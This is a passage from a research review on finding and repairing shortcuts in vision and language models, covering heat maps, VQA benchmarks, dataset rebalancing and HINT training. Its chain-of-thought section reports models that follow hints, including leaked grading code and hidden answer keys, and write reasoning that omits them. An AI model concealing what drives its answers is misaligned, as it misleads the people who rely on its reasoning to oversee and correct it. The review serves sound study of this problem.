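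The maps also gave false alarms. When a sound model received tagged images, its maps had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map, although the model did not use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test further, for example by removing the tag, rather than proof of a shortcut.

The team compared the maps of models that rely on the cue with those of sound models, using images without the cue to represent a developer who doesn't know about it. The similarity for integrated gradients was 0.35, and they conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. That figure alone isn't enough to establish this, because their own rule of thumb counts 0.35 as a weak resemblance, so the maps did differ. But a developer rarely has a sound copy of the model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image gives no reason to suspect tags.

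This part of the test is harder than finding shortcuts in many QA datasets. A shortcut based on the words "What sport is" applies to questions that contain those words, so a developer who looks through ordinary examples will see the cue.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible shortcuts. Besides heat maps, the study tried concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates with images, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. The median ratings were as follows.

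| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that people rejected the shortcut model only when they had concept scores and knew what to look for. That is a fair summary, but explanations also had some effect on people who were not told what to look for. Their median rating of the shortcut model fell from 4 to 3 with each kind of explanation, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Heat maps and concept scores did this without lowering the median for the sound model. However, a rating of 3 shows only that people doubted the model, and a developer would need to know what was wrong with it to repair it.

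*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion and proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown. It claims only that some explanations may be effective.

### Predicting a model that answers questions about images

The closest experiment on question answering is *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* by Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018). In it, 280 online workers tried to predict the behaviour of a VQA model with no planted shortcut. Like other models of its time, it answered many questions from their first few words. Someone who understood this shortcut should be able to predict the answers it produces.

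Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Others predicted the exact answer, often for images unrelated to the question. During the first 50 images, some workers learned after each guess what the model had done, and the second 50 images were the test.

Feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the model's success or failure from 62.7% to about 76%. Their accuracy at predicting its exact answer rose from 21.3% to 51.1%, compared with 31.4% for always naming the model's most common answer to the question. By watching the model's answers, workers learned, for example, that it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, which is a language prior.

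The explanations made no statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. They were bar charts of the model's confidence in its top five answers, maps of the model's attention over the image and question, and heat maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. The researchers tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

The heat maps may still have held useful information that people could not extract by eye. A small network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for a similar predictor given the question and image features. The experiment used only seven questions, and its workers were not developers. Still, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared explanations with the simplest alternative, watching what the model does, and found that watching worked better.

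### Reasons that leave out the cause

Written reasons would be easier to use than heat maps if models named their shortcuts, but models can leave them out. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a cue to the prompt and read the step-by-step reasoning that followed. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. According to a summary by Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, models moved towards the suggested option and wrote reasoning to justify it, without mentioning the cue.

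In their example about oil spills, GPT-3.5 was given a neutral prompt and reasoned that a spill typically reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured another option, it argued that oil can break down and increase the nutrients. Someone who read only the second argument would see a mistake about ecology and might try to correct the model's knowledge of the subject.

Turpin and colleagues ran a related test with questions adapted from BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reuses these questions and gives an example in which two women are on a conference panel. One uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is confidently answering questions. The model must say which woman knew her material, but the text doesn't state this. A model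 can cite the women's behaviour to justify its answer, whether or not the wheelchair influenced its choice. Turpin and colleagues found that stereotypes influenced answers on this task without appearing in the reasoning.

Matton and colleagues later found another, previously unknown influence on the same task. Safety measures partly shaped the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models' explanations left this out too. The researchers found it by changing the questions and comparing the real effects on the answers with those stated in the explanations, which would not have revealed it on their own.

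Models trained to reason at length before answering might have been expected to do better. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. Luo and colleagues set out the measure. It uses only the set 𝓕 of questions where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option *h*:

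$$\text{Verb}=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbf{1}[E\text{ mentions }h\text{ as a reason}],\;1\Big\}$$

*E* is the written reasoning, and the factor *α*, which is at most 1, corrects for answers that would have changed by chance. Chen and colleagues found, according to Young, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

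### Measurements from 2026

Luo and colleagues obtained lower scores from two small current models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. Young's rates were mostly far higher and varied with the kind of hint. His 12 models acknowledged hints about illicit access to the answers in 79.4% of cases, but hints about an answer they had supposedly given earlier in only 35.5%. For DeepSeek-R1 he measured 74.8%, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. His hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the difference.

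Another part of the gap from the 2025 figure probably comes from the judge, the language model that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models, gave the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts to Claude 3 Opus and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8. The older judge found far fewer acknowledgements, and its result was close to the 2025 figure. We can't tell which judge is correct because there is no agreed right answer to check against. Any single percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is is therefore suspect.

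The replication also found that recent Claude models still use such hints, though less than the older models did. This corrects a claim in some of Anthropic's reports on its models that recent Claude models had almost stopped using them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints about as often as the Claude models or more often, and rarely mentioned them. The judge could read only summaries of the reasoning from these and other recent closed models, and the summaries may have left out some acknowledgements.

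All thirty models the project tested acknowledged hints less often when the hint was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. A model might have reached some correct answers without the hint, so the project dropped every question that the model solved unaided in any of five attempts. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model. If the same pattern holds for dataset shortcuts, models mention a shortcut less often when it leads them to the correct answer.

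A developer who reads both the full reasoning and the answer will still miss some hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had changed, and in 11.8% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

All of these studies test something easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the judge knows what the hint is and searches for it. The hint is also in the prompt, so the model can refer to it, whereas a habit learned in training, such as answering "tennis", doesn't appear there.

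### Confirming a suspicion or narrowing a search

Some researchers think this line of work sets too high a standard for explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares written reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for hard problems. On this view, the reasoning can be informative even if it is incomplete.

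A low rate of acknowledgement is also less of a problem for finding a fault in a model than for checking a single answer. Suppose a model mentions a cue in only 25% of the answers that the cue influences. If the mentions are independent, a developer who reads ten such answers has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention. Reading more answers does not help if the model never mentions the cue, as with gender in the nurse example. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that followed a cue and found that, for most kinds of cue, the reasoning never mentioned it.

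*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard: an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is close to the test that Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave their workers. Judged this way, the paper concludes, models' explanations of themselves do help. Luo and colleagues use a measure of this kind, which compares an observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

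$$NSG=\frac{acc_{with}-acc_{without}}{1-acc_{without}}$$

A score of 1 means the explanation removed all of the observer's errors, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Gemma-4-12B scored −0.19 and Qwen3.5-9B scored −0.08, though Qwen's score is within the margin of error of zero. These results don't refute the evidence that explanations help, because the team had picked questions where a hint had changed the answer. But they suggest that explanations that help on ordinary questions can mislead on questions where the model uses a shortcut, which are the ones a developer debugging a model cares about.

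Explanations can also help narrow a search as one part of a larger method. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose features of an application that might sway a decision about hiring, loans or university admission. Their system then tested whether each feature changed the decisions of seven models, and set aside any that the models openly cited as a reason. The remaining features included familiar influences such as gender and race, and others that nobody had reported in these models, such as fluency in Spanish and formality of writing. The system found these influences by generating and testing many guesses, and used the models' written reasoning to help rule features out.

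### Repairs that do not need a truthful explanation

If a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal a shortcut, a developer can still try to reduce the shortcut's effect. Luo and colleagues do this without training. They ask the model a question, have a second model delete every detail that the explanation did not credit with influencing the answer, and ask again. For example, if the explanation did not mention gender, the second model removes it from the question. On questions with hints, a version of Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. The method changes the answer to fit the explanation, so the explanation need not have been true of the original answer. The risk is that if the explanation omits a relevant fact, that fact will be deleted from the question.

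Chua and colleagues changed the model instead, with a method they call bias-augmented consistency training. They had GPT-3.5 answer thousands of plain questions, with and without written reasoning. They then added a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer to each question and trained the model to give its original response anyway. They did not have to check whether that response was correct or its reasoning truthful, because it only had to be free of the suggestion's influence.

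They measured the influence of a cue as the rise in how often the model chose the wrong answer *h* that the cue favoured:

$$BRR=P(h\mid\text{prompt with cue})-P(h\mid\text{plain prompt})$$

They measured how often the model changed its answer when asked "Are you sure?" and when the order of two texts was switched. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on its own responses to the questions without cues. The figures are percentages.

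| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (the only cue in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square next to the answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Faulty argument in the prompt | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average over the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

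Training against one cue thus reduced the influence of most others, even on question sets that were new to the model. This is useful for unknown shortcuts because nobody has to find each one first. The control shows that most of the gain came from pairing cues with unaffected responses, not from further training alone. Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%.

The written reasoning contributed little to this success. Training on answers alone still lowered the average for the unseen cues to 29.9%, compared with 26.6% when the training included reasoning. Training also did not make the model disclose its influences more often. Among answers that followed the user's suggestion, the share that mentioned it fell from 4% before training to zero afterward.

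The method needs a version of the question without the cue, which doesn't exist when the cue is the order of the options. It also didn't make the model more consistent when the team reworded a question. On some tasks that required repeating a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, so the model may have learned to disregard users a little too readily.

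## Changing the questions and the training data

A shortcut works only if it produces correct answers on the data, so the most common repair is to change the data. New training data can change what a model learns, while new test data only make it harder to score well by using the shortcut. For most of the older repairs of either kind, researchers identified the problem by counting answers, withholding part of the input or reading the questions, not by using an explanation of a model.

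### Rules that turn right answers into wrong ones

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presents a method for finding rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make a model fail. It expresses these rewordings as find-and-replace rules, one of which doubles the question mark. A SQuAD model correctly answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but with two question marks it answered "more than 1,050,000". The rule turned 202 of the model's correct answers, about 3%, into wrong ones.

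The method needs only the model's answers, not attributions or access to its internals. It begins by paraphrasing each question *x*. Translation systems turn the question into Portuguese or French and back into English, which gives a probability for every possible rewording *x′*. The method compares this with the probability of getting the original question back:

$$S(x,x')=\min\left(1,\frac{P(x'\mid x)}{P(x\mid x)}\right)$$

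A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores above a threshold, which the team set using online workers' judgements. An equivalent paraphrase is useful if it also changes a correct answer from the model.

Next, the method turns each useful paraphrase into candidate rules. If "Which color is it?" breaks an answer that "What color is it?" got right, the candidates include "What → Which" and "What NOUN → Which NOUN", where NOUN stands for any noun. The method discards rules that keep the meaning less than 90% of the time. This eliminates "What → Which", which would produce "Which is he doing?". From the remaining rules it picks a set *R* of at most *B* rules that together break as many answers as possible:

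$$\max_{|R|\le B}\;\sum_{x}\;\max_{r\in R}\;S(x,r(x))\cdot SEA(x,r(x))$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the question after applying rule *r*, and *SEA* is 1 if the rule keeps the meaning but changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each question counts only once, through its best rule, so a rule that breaks the same questions as another adds nothing.

Finally, people approve the rules. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. For a VQA model, the participants accepted an average of 8.7 of the 20 rules found by the search. They rejected, for instance, a rule that changed "on" to "in", because it produced questions like "What is in?". The accepted rules broke 14.2% of the model's correct answers. Before seeing these rules, the participants had tried to write their own, with immediate feedback on each attempt.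 Those rules broke only 3.0%, and writing them took about 17 minutes, compared with 10 for judging the search's rules.

To repair the VQA model, the team rewrote the training questions using the four rules that at least 20 people had accepted, then retrained the model on the original and rewritten questions together. On rewritten test questions, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. On ordinary questions, it rose from 44.4% to 45.7%, a change no larger than retraining with a different random seed would produce. For a film review classifier retrained with 16 rules, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 3.4% on rewritten reviews and from 22.1% to 21.3% on ordinary ones.

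This is an early case of both finding a fault and repairing it. Each rule is a tested statement about what changes the model's answers, so it is hard to call unfaithful. But a rule doesn't show why the answers change. Ribeiro and colleagues explained the problem with "which" by looking at the training data, where every question began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". A count of first words would have shown the same gap. The gain is also narrow, because the team used the same four rules for retraining and testing. They did not check whether the model also improved on other rewordings, or whether random paraphrases would have helped as much.

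Attributions can also help researchers choose which words to change. Ho and colleagues report that Rychalska and colleagues used LIME to find important question words, and that replacing some of them with synonyms lowered accuracy. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built an automatic pipeline that uses attention scores to find suspected shortcut words and then tries to reduce the model's reliance on them, but they tested it on sentiment and occupation classification, not on question answering.

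### Two images for every question

Goyal and colleagues also concluded from the answer counts behind the "tennis" example that repairing the dataset would require different answers to the same question. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and those beginning "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. A model could learn both patterns even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset.

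For VQA v2, online workers saw a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original. They chose an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other people then answered the question for the new image. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image, often because the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the new majority answer was the same as the old one. The dataset is therefore only partly balanced, but the average entropy of the answers to each type of question rose by 56%.

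Models trained on the old data did much worse on the new test questions, with the best one falling from 60.36% to 54.22%. Much of what it regained through retraining came from the extra data, so how much the image adds is a better sign of whether retraining reduced the language prior. The table compares a model that receives only the question with a similar one that also receives the image, both tested on the new questions.

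| Training data | Question only (%) | Question and image (%) | Added by the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 41.40 | 47.56 | 6.2 |
| New, cut to the old size | 41.47 | 49.23 | 7.8 |
| New, all of it | 43.01 | 51.62 | 8.6 |

Balanced training made the image somewhat more useful to the model, even without extra data, which is modest evidence that balancing worked for the intended reason. But much of the prior remained, since a model given no image still answered 43% of the questions correctly.

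Goyal and colleagues made this repair without using explanations, but the image pairs allowed them to build a model that explains its answer with a counterexample, a similar image for which it would answer the same question differently.

### Questions meant to need two documents

The shortcut in HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions, is harder to count. Online workers wrote each question so that answering it would require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the usual setting, a model receives the two relevant paragraphs and eight distractors, which are unhelpful paragraphs on similar subjects.

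One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without knowing anything about the reserve.

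Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, measured how often this happens with a partial-input test. They trained a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and gives an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The final answer comes from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model could not combine two paragraphs, yet its F1 score was 67.08, close to the 69.76 of the best system on the public leaderboard. People also did nearly as well without one of the two relevant paragraphs, scoring 82.06 compared with 87.37 with both.

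The team then read 100 of the questions that link two articles through a shared person, place or thing. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question. Of the rest, 26 contained more clues than a reader needed, 8 asked for a single fact, and 4 had faulty answers.

To strengthen the distractors, Min and colleagues took 50 paragraphs similar to each question and kept the eight that their model scored as most likely to contain an answer. The model's score fell to 46.84, then recovered to 60.10 when they retrained it with distractors chosen the same way. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it cannot have learned to combine two and must have found other clues within single paragraphs. This is a reason to be cautious about all repairs by retraining.

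### Adding misleading documents

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, read 50 questions of the same linking type and found that 26 had a shortcut. One question is about the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. No other paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer just by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal wrote a program to create better distractors instead of searching for them.

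The program copies the paragraph containing the answer and, in the copy, replaces the answer with a similar word, here "Delhi". It then replaces the company's name with the title of a random article, "Valencia Street Circuit", which breaks the link to Warrier. A model that looks only for keywords now finds two possible headquarters, but the correct answer is still Mumbai. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one. They also added a genuine article with the same title as each fake, so that models could not spot the fakes by their unfamiliar titles.

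They tested four models, two of which attend to different parts of the question in two steps. Some models also learned to mark the sentences that people had labelled as evidence. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the correct answer exactly.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, fakes in test | Training with fakes, ordinary test | Training with fakes, fakes in test |
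| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| One-step, evidence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, evidence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

When adding fake documents changed the one-step model's answer from correct to wrong, the wrong answer overlapped with a fake document 96.3% of the time. Training with fake documents recovered most of the lost performance, and almost all of it for the models that also had evidence labels. Those labels are a kind of human explanation, but Jiang and Bansal did not repeat the training with randomly chosen sentences labeled as evidence, so their results don't show whether the labels had to be correct.

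It is also uncertain whether the retrained models learned to connect the two documents. The same program made the fakes for training and for testing, and its text can be odd in ways a model might learn to recognise. The fake in the example, for instance, places Delhi in Maharashtra, which is Mumbai's state. Jiang and Bansal ruled out one such giveaway, the random titles, by showing that models trained without the matching genuine articles did equally well on tests that included them. Other giveaways may remain, and the recovery of Min and colleagues' one-paragraph model shows that retraining can easily replace one shortcut with another.

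### Writing questions that resist the shortcut

In *MuSiQue*, a later dataset, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made the test for shortcuts part of writing the questions. They took simple questions from existing datasets and joined two if the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. The question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three: where he died (Belfast), which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland) and what currency people use there (the pound sterling).

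A combined question should fail if a model *M* can skip a step. For every simple question *q*<sub>i</sub> with answer *a*<sub>i</sub> that depends on an earlier question *q*<sub>j</sub>, the ideal condition is

$$M(q_i^{m_j};C)\neq a_i\quad\text{and}\quad M(q_i;\varnothing)\neq a_i$$

The first part hides the earlier answer in *q*<sub>i</sub> and gives the model the paragraphs *C*. The second part applies to every simple question. It gives the model the full question but no paragraphs, to rule out answers from memory. In practice, the team trained models on part of the questions, tested them on the rest and allowed some overlap between the models' answers and the right ones. Only 26.5% of the questions that could serve as a second step passed.

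They also made sure that no simple question, answer or relevant paragraph in the training set appeared in the test set, and drew the distractors from paragraphs relevant to other questions. The next table gives F1 scores for a model that uses one paragraph and one that reads all 20, on MuSiQue and on versions that each leave out one of these steps.

| Version of the dataset | One paragraph | All paragraphs | Difference |
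| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 42.3 | 10.3 |
| Without the filter for skipped steps | 59.2 | 60.6 | 1.4 |
| With an ordinary random split | 85.1 | 87.3 | 2.2 |

The differences in score show that reading all the paragraphs hardly helped until both safeguards were in place. They are more informative than the low scores alone, which could simply mean that MuSiQue is hard. The comparison with the unfiltered version is not exact, because a model wrote that version's combined questions. On HotpotQA, a one-paragraph model trained on the same number of questions scored 64.8, twice its score on MuSiQue.

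A stricter version pairs each question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one step. The model must identify which of the two is answerable. On this version, the one-paragraph model scored 2.3 and the best full model scored 34.8.

Researchers still use MuSiQue, for example in *ConRAG* (2026), which infers relations across several documents. But MuSiQue's filter can only exclude shortcuts that the models used for filtering in 2021 could learn. A current model may well know from its training that people in Belfast pay in pounds. As with HotpotQA, researchers found the shortcuts by withholding part of the input, and the main result was a better test.

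### Training a simple model on the test questions

A similar idea has reached current image and video benchmarks. An ordinary partial-input test shows what a model can already answer without the video, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, divide a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them and test it on the fifth, rotating until the model has answered every question. The score *s*(*x*) of a question *x* is the probability the trained model gives to the correct option, or its accuracy if the answer is a number. Subtracting the same model's score before training, *s*<sub>ZS</sub>(*x*), isolates what it learned from the other questions:

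$$\Delta s(x)=s(x)-s_{ZS}(x)$$

On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, this training raised Qwen2-7B's average score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the score barely changed. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, presumably from knowledge it already had, so the two benchmarks need different fixes.

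To find which patterns mattered, Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees and shows how much each feature contributes. For questions about an object's size, the average size of that kind of object in the other questions accounted for 97% of the feature importance. Dishwashers, for example, averaged 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so anyone who knows the average can answer without watching the video. This suggests specific repairs, such as removing the questions about dishwashers or filming objects whose sizes vary more.

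Brown and colleagues acknowledge that these importances explain the forest and not how a video model answers. This is less of a problem for repairing a benchmark, because the designer only needs to know that an exploitable pattern exists. Simpler methods such as counting also found several patterns. Over half of the answers to "how many" questions were "2", and in another benchmark, CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions about them.

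The patterns do affect models that train on similar data. The team trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so the model could have gained most of the improvement without getting better at interpreting video.

To make a revised benchmark, they hand-wrote filters for each question type, using patterns like the average sizes, and removed 54% of the questions. They then compared the trained model's scores with and without video. Removing questions that are easy to guess is bound to lower the score without video, so the useful comparison is with the scores after removing questions at random.

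| Questions removed | Gap between scores with and without video |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.4 |
| 54%, at random | 12.4 |
| 54%, by an automatic procedure within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54%, by hand-written filters | 16.7 |

This is the benchmark equivalent of a random-explanation control, and the hand-written filters pass it. The automatic procedure, which repeatedly removes the highest-scoring questions and retrains the forest, does less well. The benefit also depends on the model tested. The gap grew by 4.3 points for this model and 6.8 for a model specialized for spatial questions, but changed by between −0.5 and 2.2 points for five others.

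There is no single correct set of questions to remove. Only 68 questions appeared in both the forest's 1,000 selections and the language model's 200. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the revised benchmark tests a different mix of skills. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their test on the revised benchmark, and they warn that removing questions can create new patterns.

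### Audits and repairs in 2026

Newer work applies these tests on a larger scale. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares the stored results of models on a benchmark with a second run that leaves out the images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, put 115 video benchmarks through five levels of attack, whose attackers receive progressively more information. They start with only the answer options, then add the question, the answers to other questions, a single frame or captions, and finally shuffled or shortened video. A benchmark's exploitability is the best score among the attackers 𝒜 minus the chance score *c*:

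$$\varepsilon_{\mathcal{A}}(B)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}acc_B(a)-c$$

A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where an attacker scores within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is given the normal video. Only 38 of the 115 benchmarks survived every level, and 35 broke before the attackers had any visual information. Benchmarks released after 2024 broke this early more often (34%) than older ones (19%). Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now help write many benchmarks, leave patterns in the text.

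Some of these breaks are less serious than others. Captions of 32 frames contain much of what happens in a video, so a model that answers from them is still using information from the video. Some benchmarks also broke on the options alone partly because Gemini scored near chance even with the video.

Song and colleagues then selected 840 questions from a pool of about 505,000. Their filters removed questions that a small model could answer from the text or a single frame, and also those that an even smaller model could answer from the frames in order. The selection therefore favours questions that are hard as well as free of shortcuts. Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 points on the selected questions, though using open models as filters may have widened this gap.

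Good medical questions are scarce, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, rewrote some instead of deleting them. Across six sets of medical questions with images, 13 configurations of open models averaged 62.63% accuracy with the full input and 53.96% without the image. One suspected cue was a correct option that was longer or more specific than the others. GPT-5.4 proposed small edits to remove this cue from 306 questions while keeping the image, the question and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options less often, so the edits did not just make the questions harder in general. They may still have made the edited options more medically plausible. Reviewers checked a sample of 150 edits, covering this cue and two others, and judged 142 medically valid.

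The same team also released a set of 1,000 questions, some of them edited, on which models without the image scored 5.21%. A lack of cues alone can't explain this score, because models without any cues would score at the level of guessing, which is 20% on one of the three datasets that supplied the questions. The lower score suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text leads these models to a wrong answer, and other models may not be misled by the same questions.

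## Training visual models to look where people look

A model can still learn another shortcut after the data is changed. A more direct fix is to penalise the model during training whenever its heat map highlights the wrong part of the image. In 2019, two teams did this using records of what people consider relevant, and accuracy rose by seven to ten points on a benchmark designed to expose the language prior. A year later, a control experiment produced the same gains using random maps instead of the human records.

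### A benchmark with different answers in training and test

The benchmark was VQA-CP v2, which Agrawal and colleagues made by re-sorting VQA v2, the dataset with two images for most questions. The training and test questions in VQA v2 have similar answers, so a model still benefits from memorising the common answers.

Agrawal and colleagues pooled the questions and grouped those with the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to one group if both answers are "white", while a question about a black dog belongs to another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. The procedure favoured training groups that shared words with the test groups, so 99% of the content words in the test questions also appear in training. Test questions therefore ask about familiar things, but no training question has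 both the same opening and the same answer.

VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set. Always giving the most common training answer for a question's opening words scores 32.06% on VQA v2 and 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. The model that won the 2016 VQA competition fell from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on VQA-CP v2.

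### Maps of human attention

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the records of where people look. They showed about 800 online workers blurred images, each with a question and its answer. The workers rubbed each image with the mouse to sharpen it, uncovering only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. Other people then answered from the partly sharpened images and scored 78.7%, compared with 80.0% for the original images, so the sharpened areas contained nearly all the information needed to answer.

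Das and colleagues compared these maps with the attention weights that two VQA models gave to parts of the image before choosing an answer. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the parts of an image in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Maps by different people had a correlation of 0.62 with each other, while the better model's best maps had a correlation of 0.26 with people's maps. A program that predicts where people look in a picture when they have no question to answer reached 0.50, mainly because both its maps and people's maps favoured the centre. When the team left out human maps that favoured the centre, the program's correlation fell to −0.06 and the model's to 0.11.

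This kind of mismatch doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. Das and colleagues point out that if a region is enough to answer a question, any larger region that contains it is also enough.

### HINT, step by step

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the human maps as a training signal in *Taking a HINT*. Their method, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), starts from a trained VQA model called UpDn. UpDn detects up to 36 objects and other regions in an image, gives each an attention weight based on the question, and combines the weighted regions with the question to choose an answer. The team had maps for about 40,000 questions, or 6% of the data.

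The first step scores each region by how much attention people paid to it. For a region *r* with area *a*<sub>r</sub>, in a map *A* of height *h* and width *w*, the method averages the attention inside and outside the region and takes the inside share:

$$E_{in}=\frac{1}{a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\in r}A_{ij},\qquad E_{out}=\frac{1}{hw-a_r}\sum_{(i,j)\notin r}A_{ij},\qquad s_r=\frac{E_{in}}{E_{in}+E_{out}}$$

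The second step scores the same region by its importance to the model. The model represents each region as a list of numbers *P*<sup>r</sup>, and the score adds up the gradients of the correct answer's output *o*<sub>gt</sub> over that list:

$$\alpha_r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o_{gt}}{\partial P^r_i}$$

The human scores lie between 0 and 1 while the model's can take any value, so the third step compares only their order. It collects every pair of regions that people and the model rank differently and penalises the gap in the model's scores. The fourth step adds the ordinary training loss for answering correctly, *L*<sub>task</sub>, with a weight *λ*:

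$$L=\lambda L_{task}+\sum_{(q,r)\in M}(\alpha_q-\alpha_r)$$

Here *M* is the set of misranked pairs, in which people rank region *r* higher and the model ranks region *q* higher.

Suppose the question is "Did he hit the ball?" and people score the bat 0.9, the ball 0.7 and the crowd 0.2. The model's scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The model wrongly ranks the bat below both the ball (a gap of 0.3) and the crowd (a gap of 0.2), so the penalty is 0.5. Training lowers the penalty by making the correct answer more sensitive to the bat or less sensitive to the ball and the crowd.

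The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test in per cent. "Other" covers questions whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number.

| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
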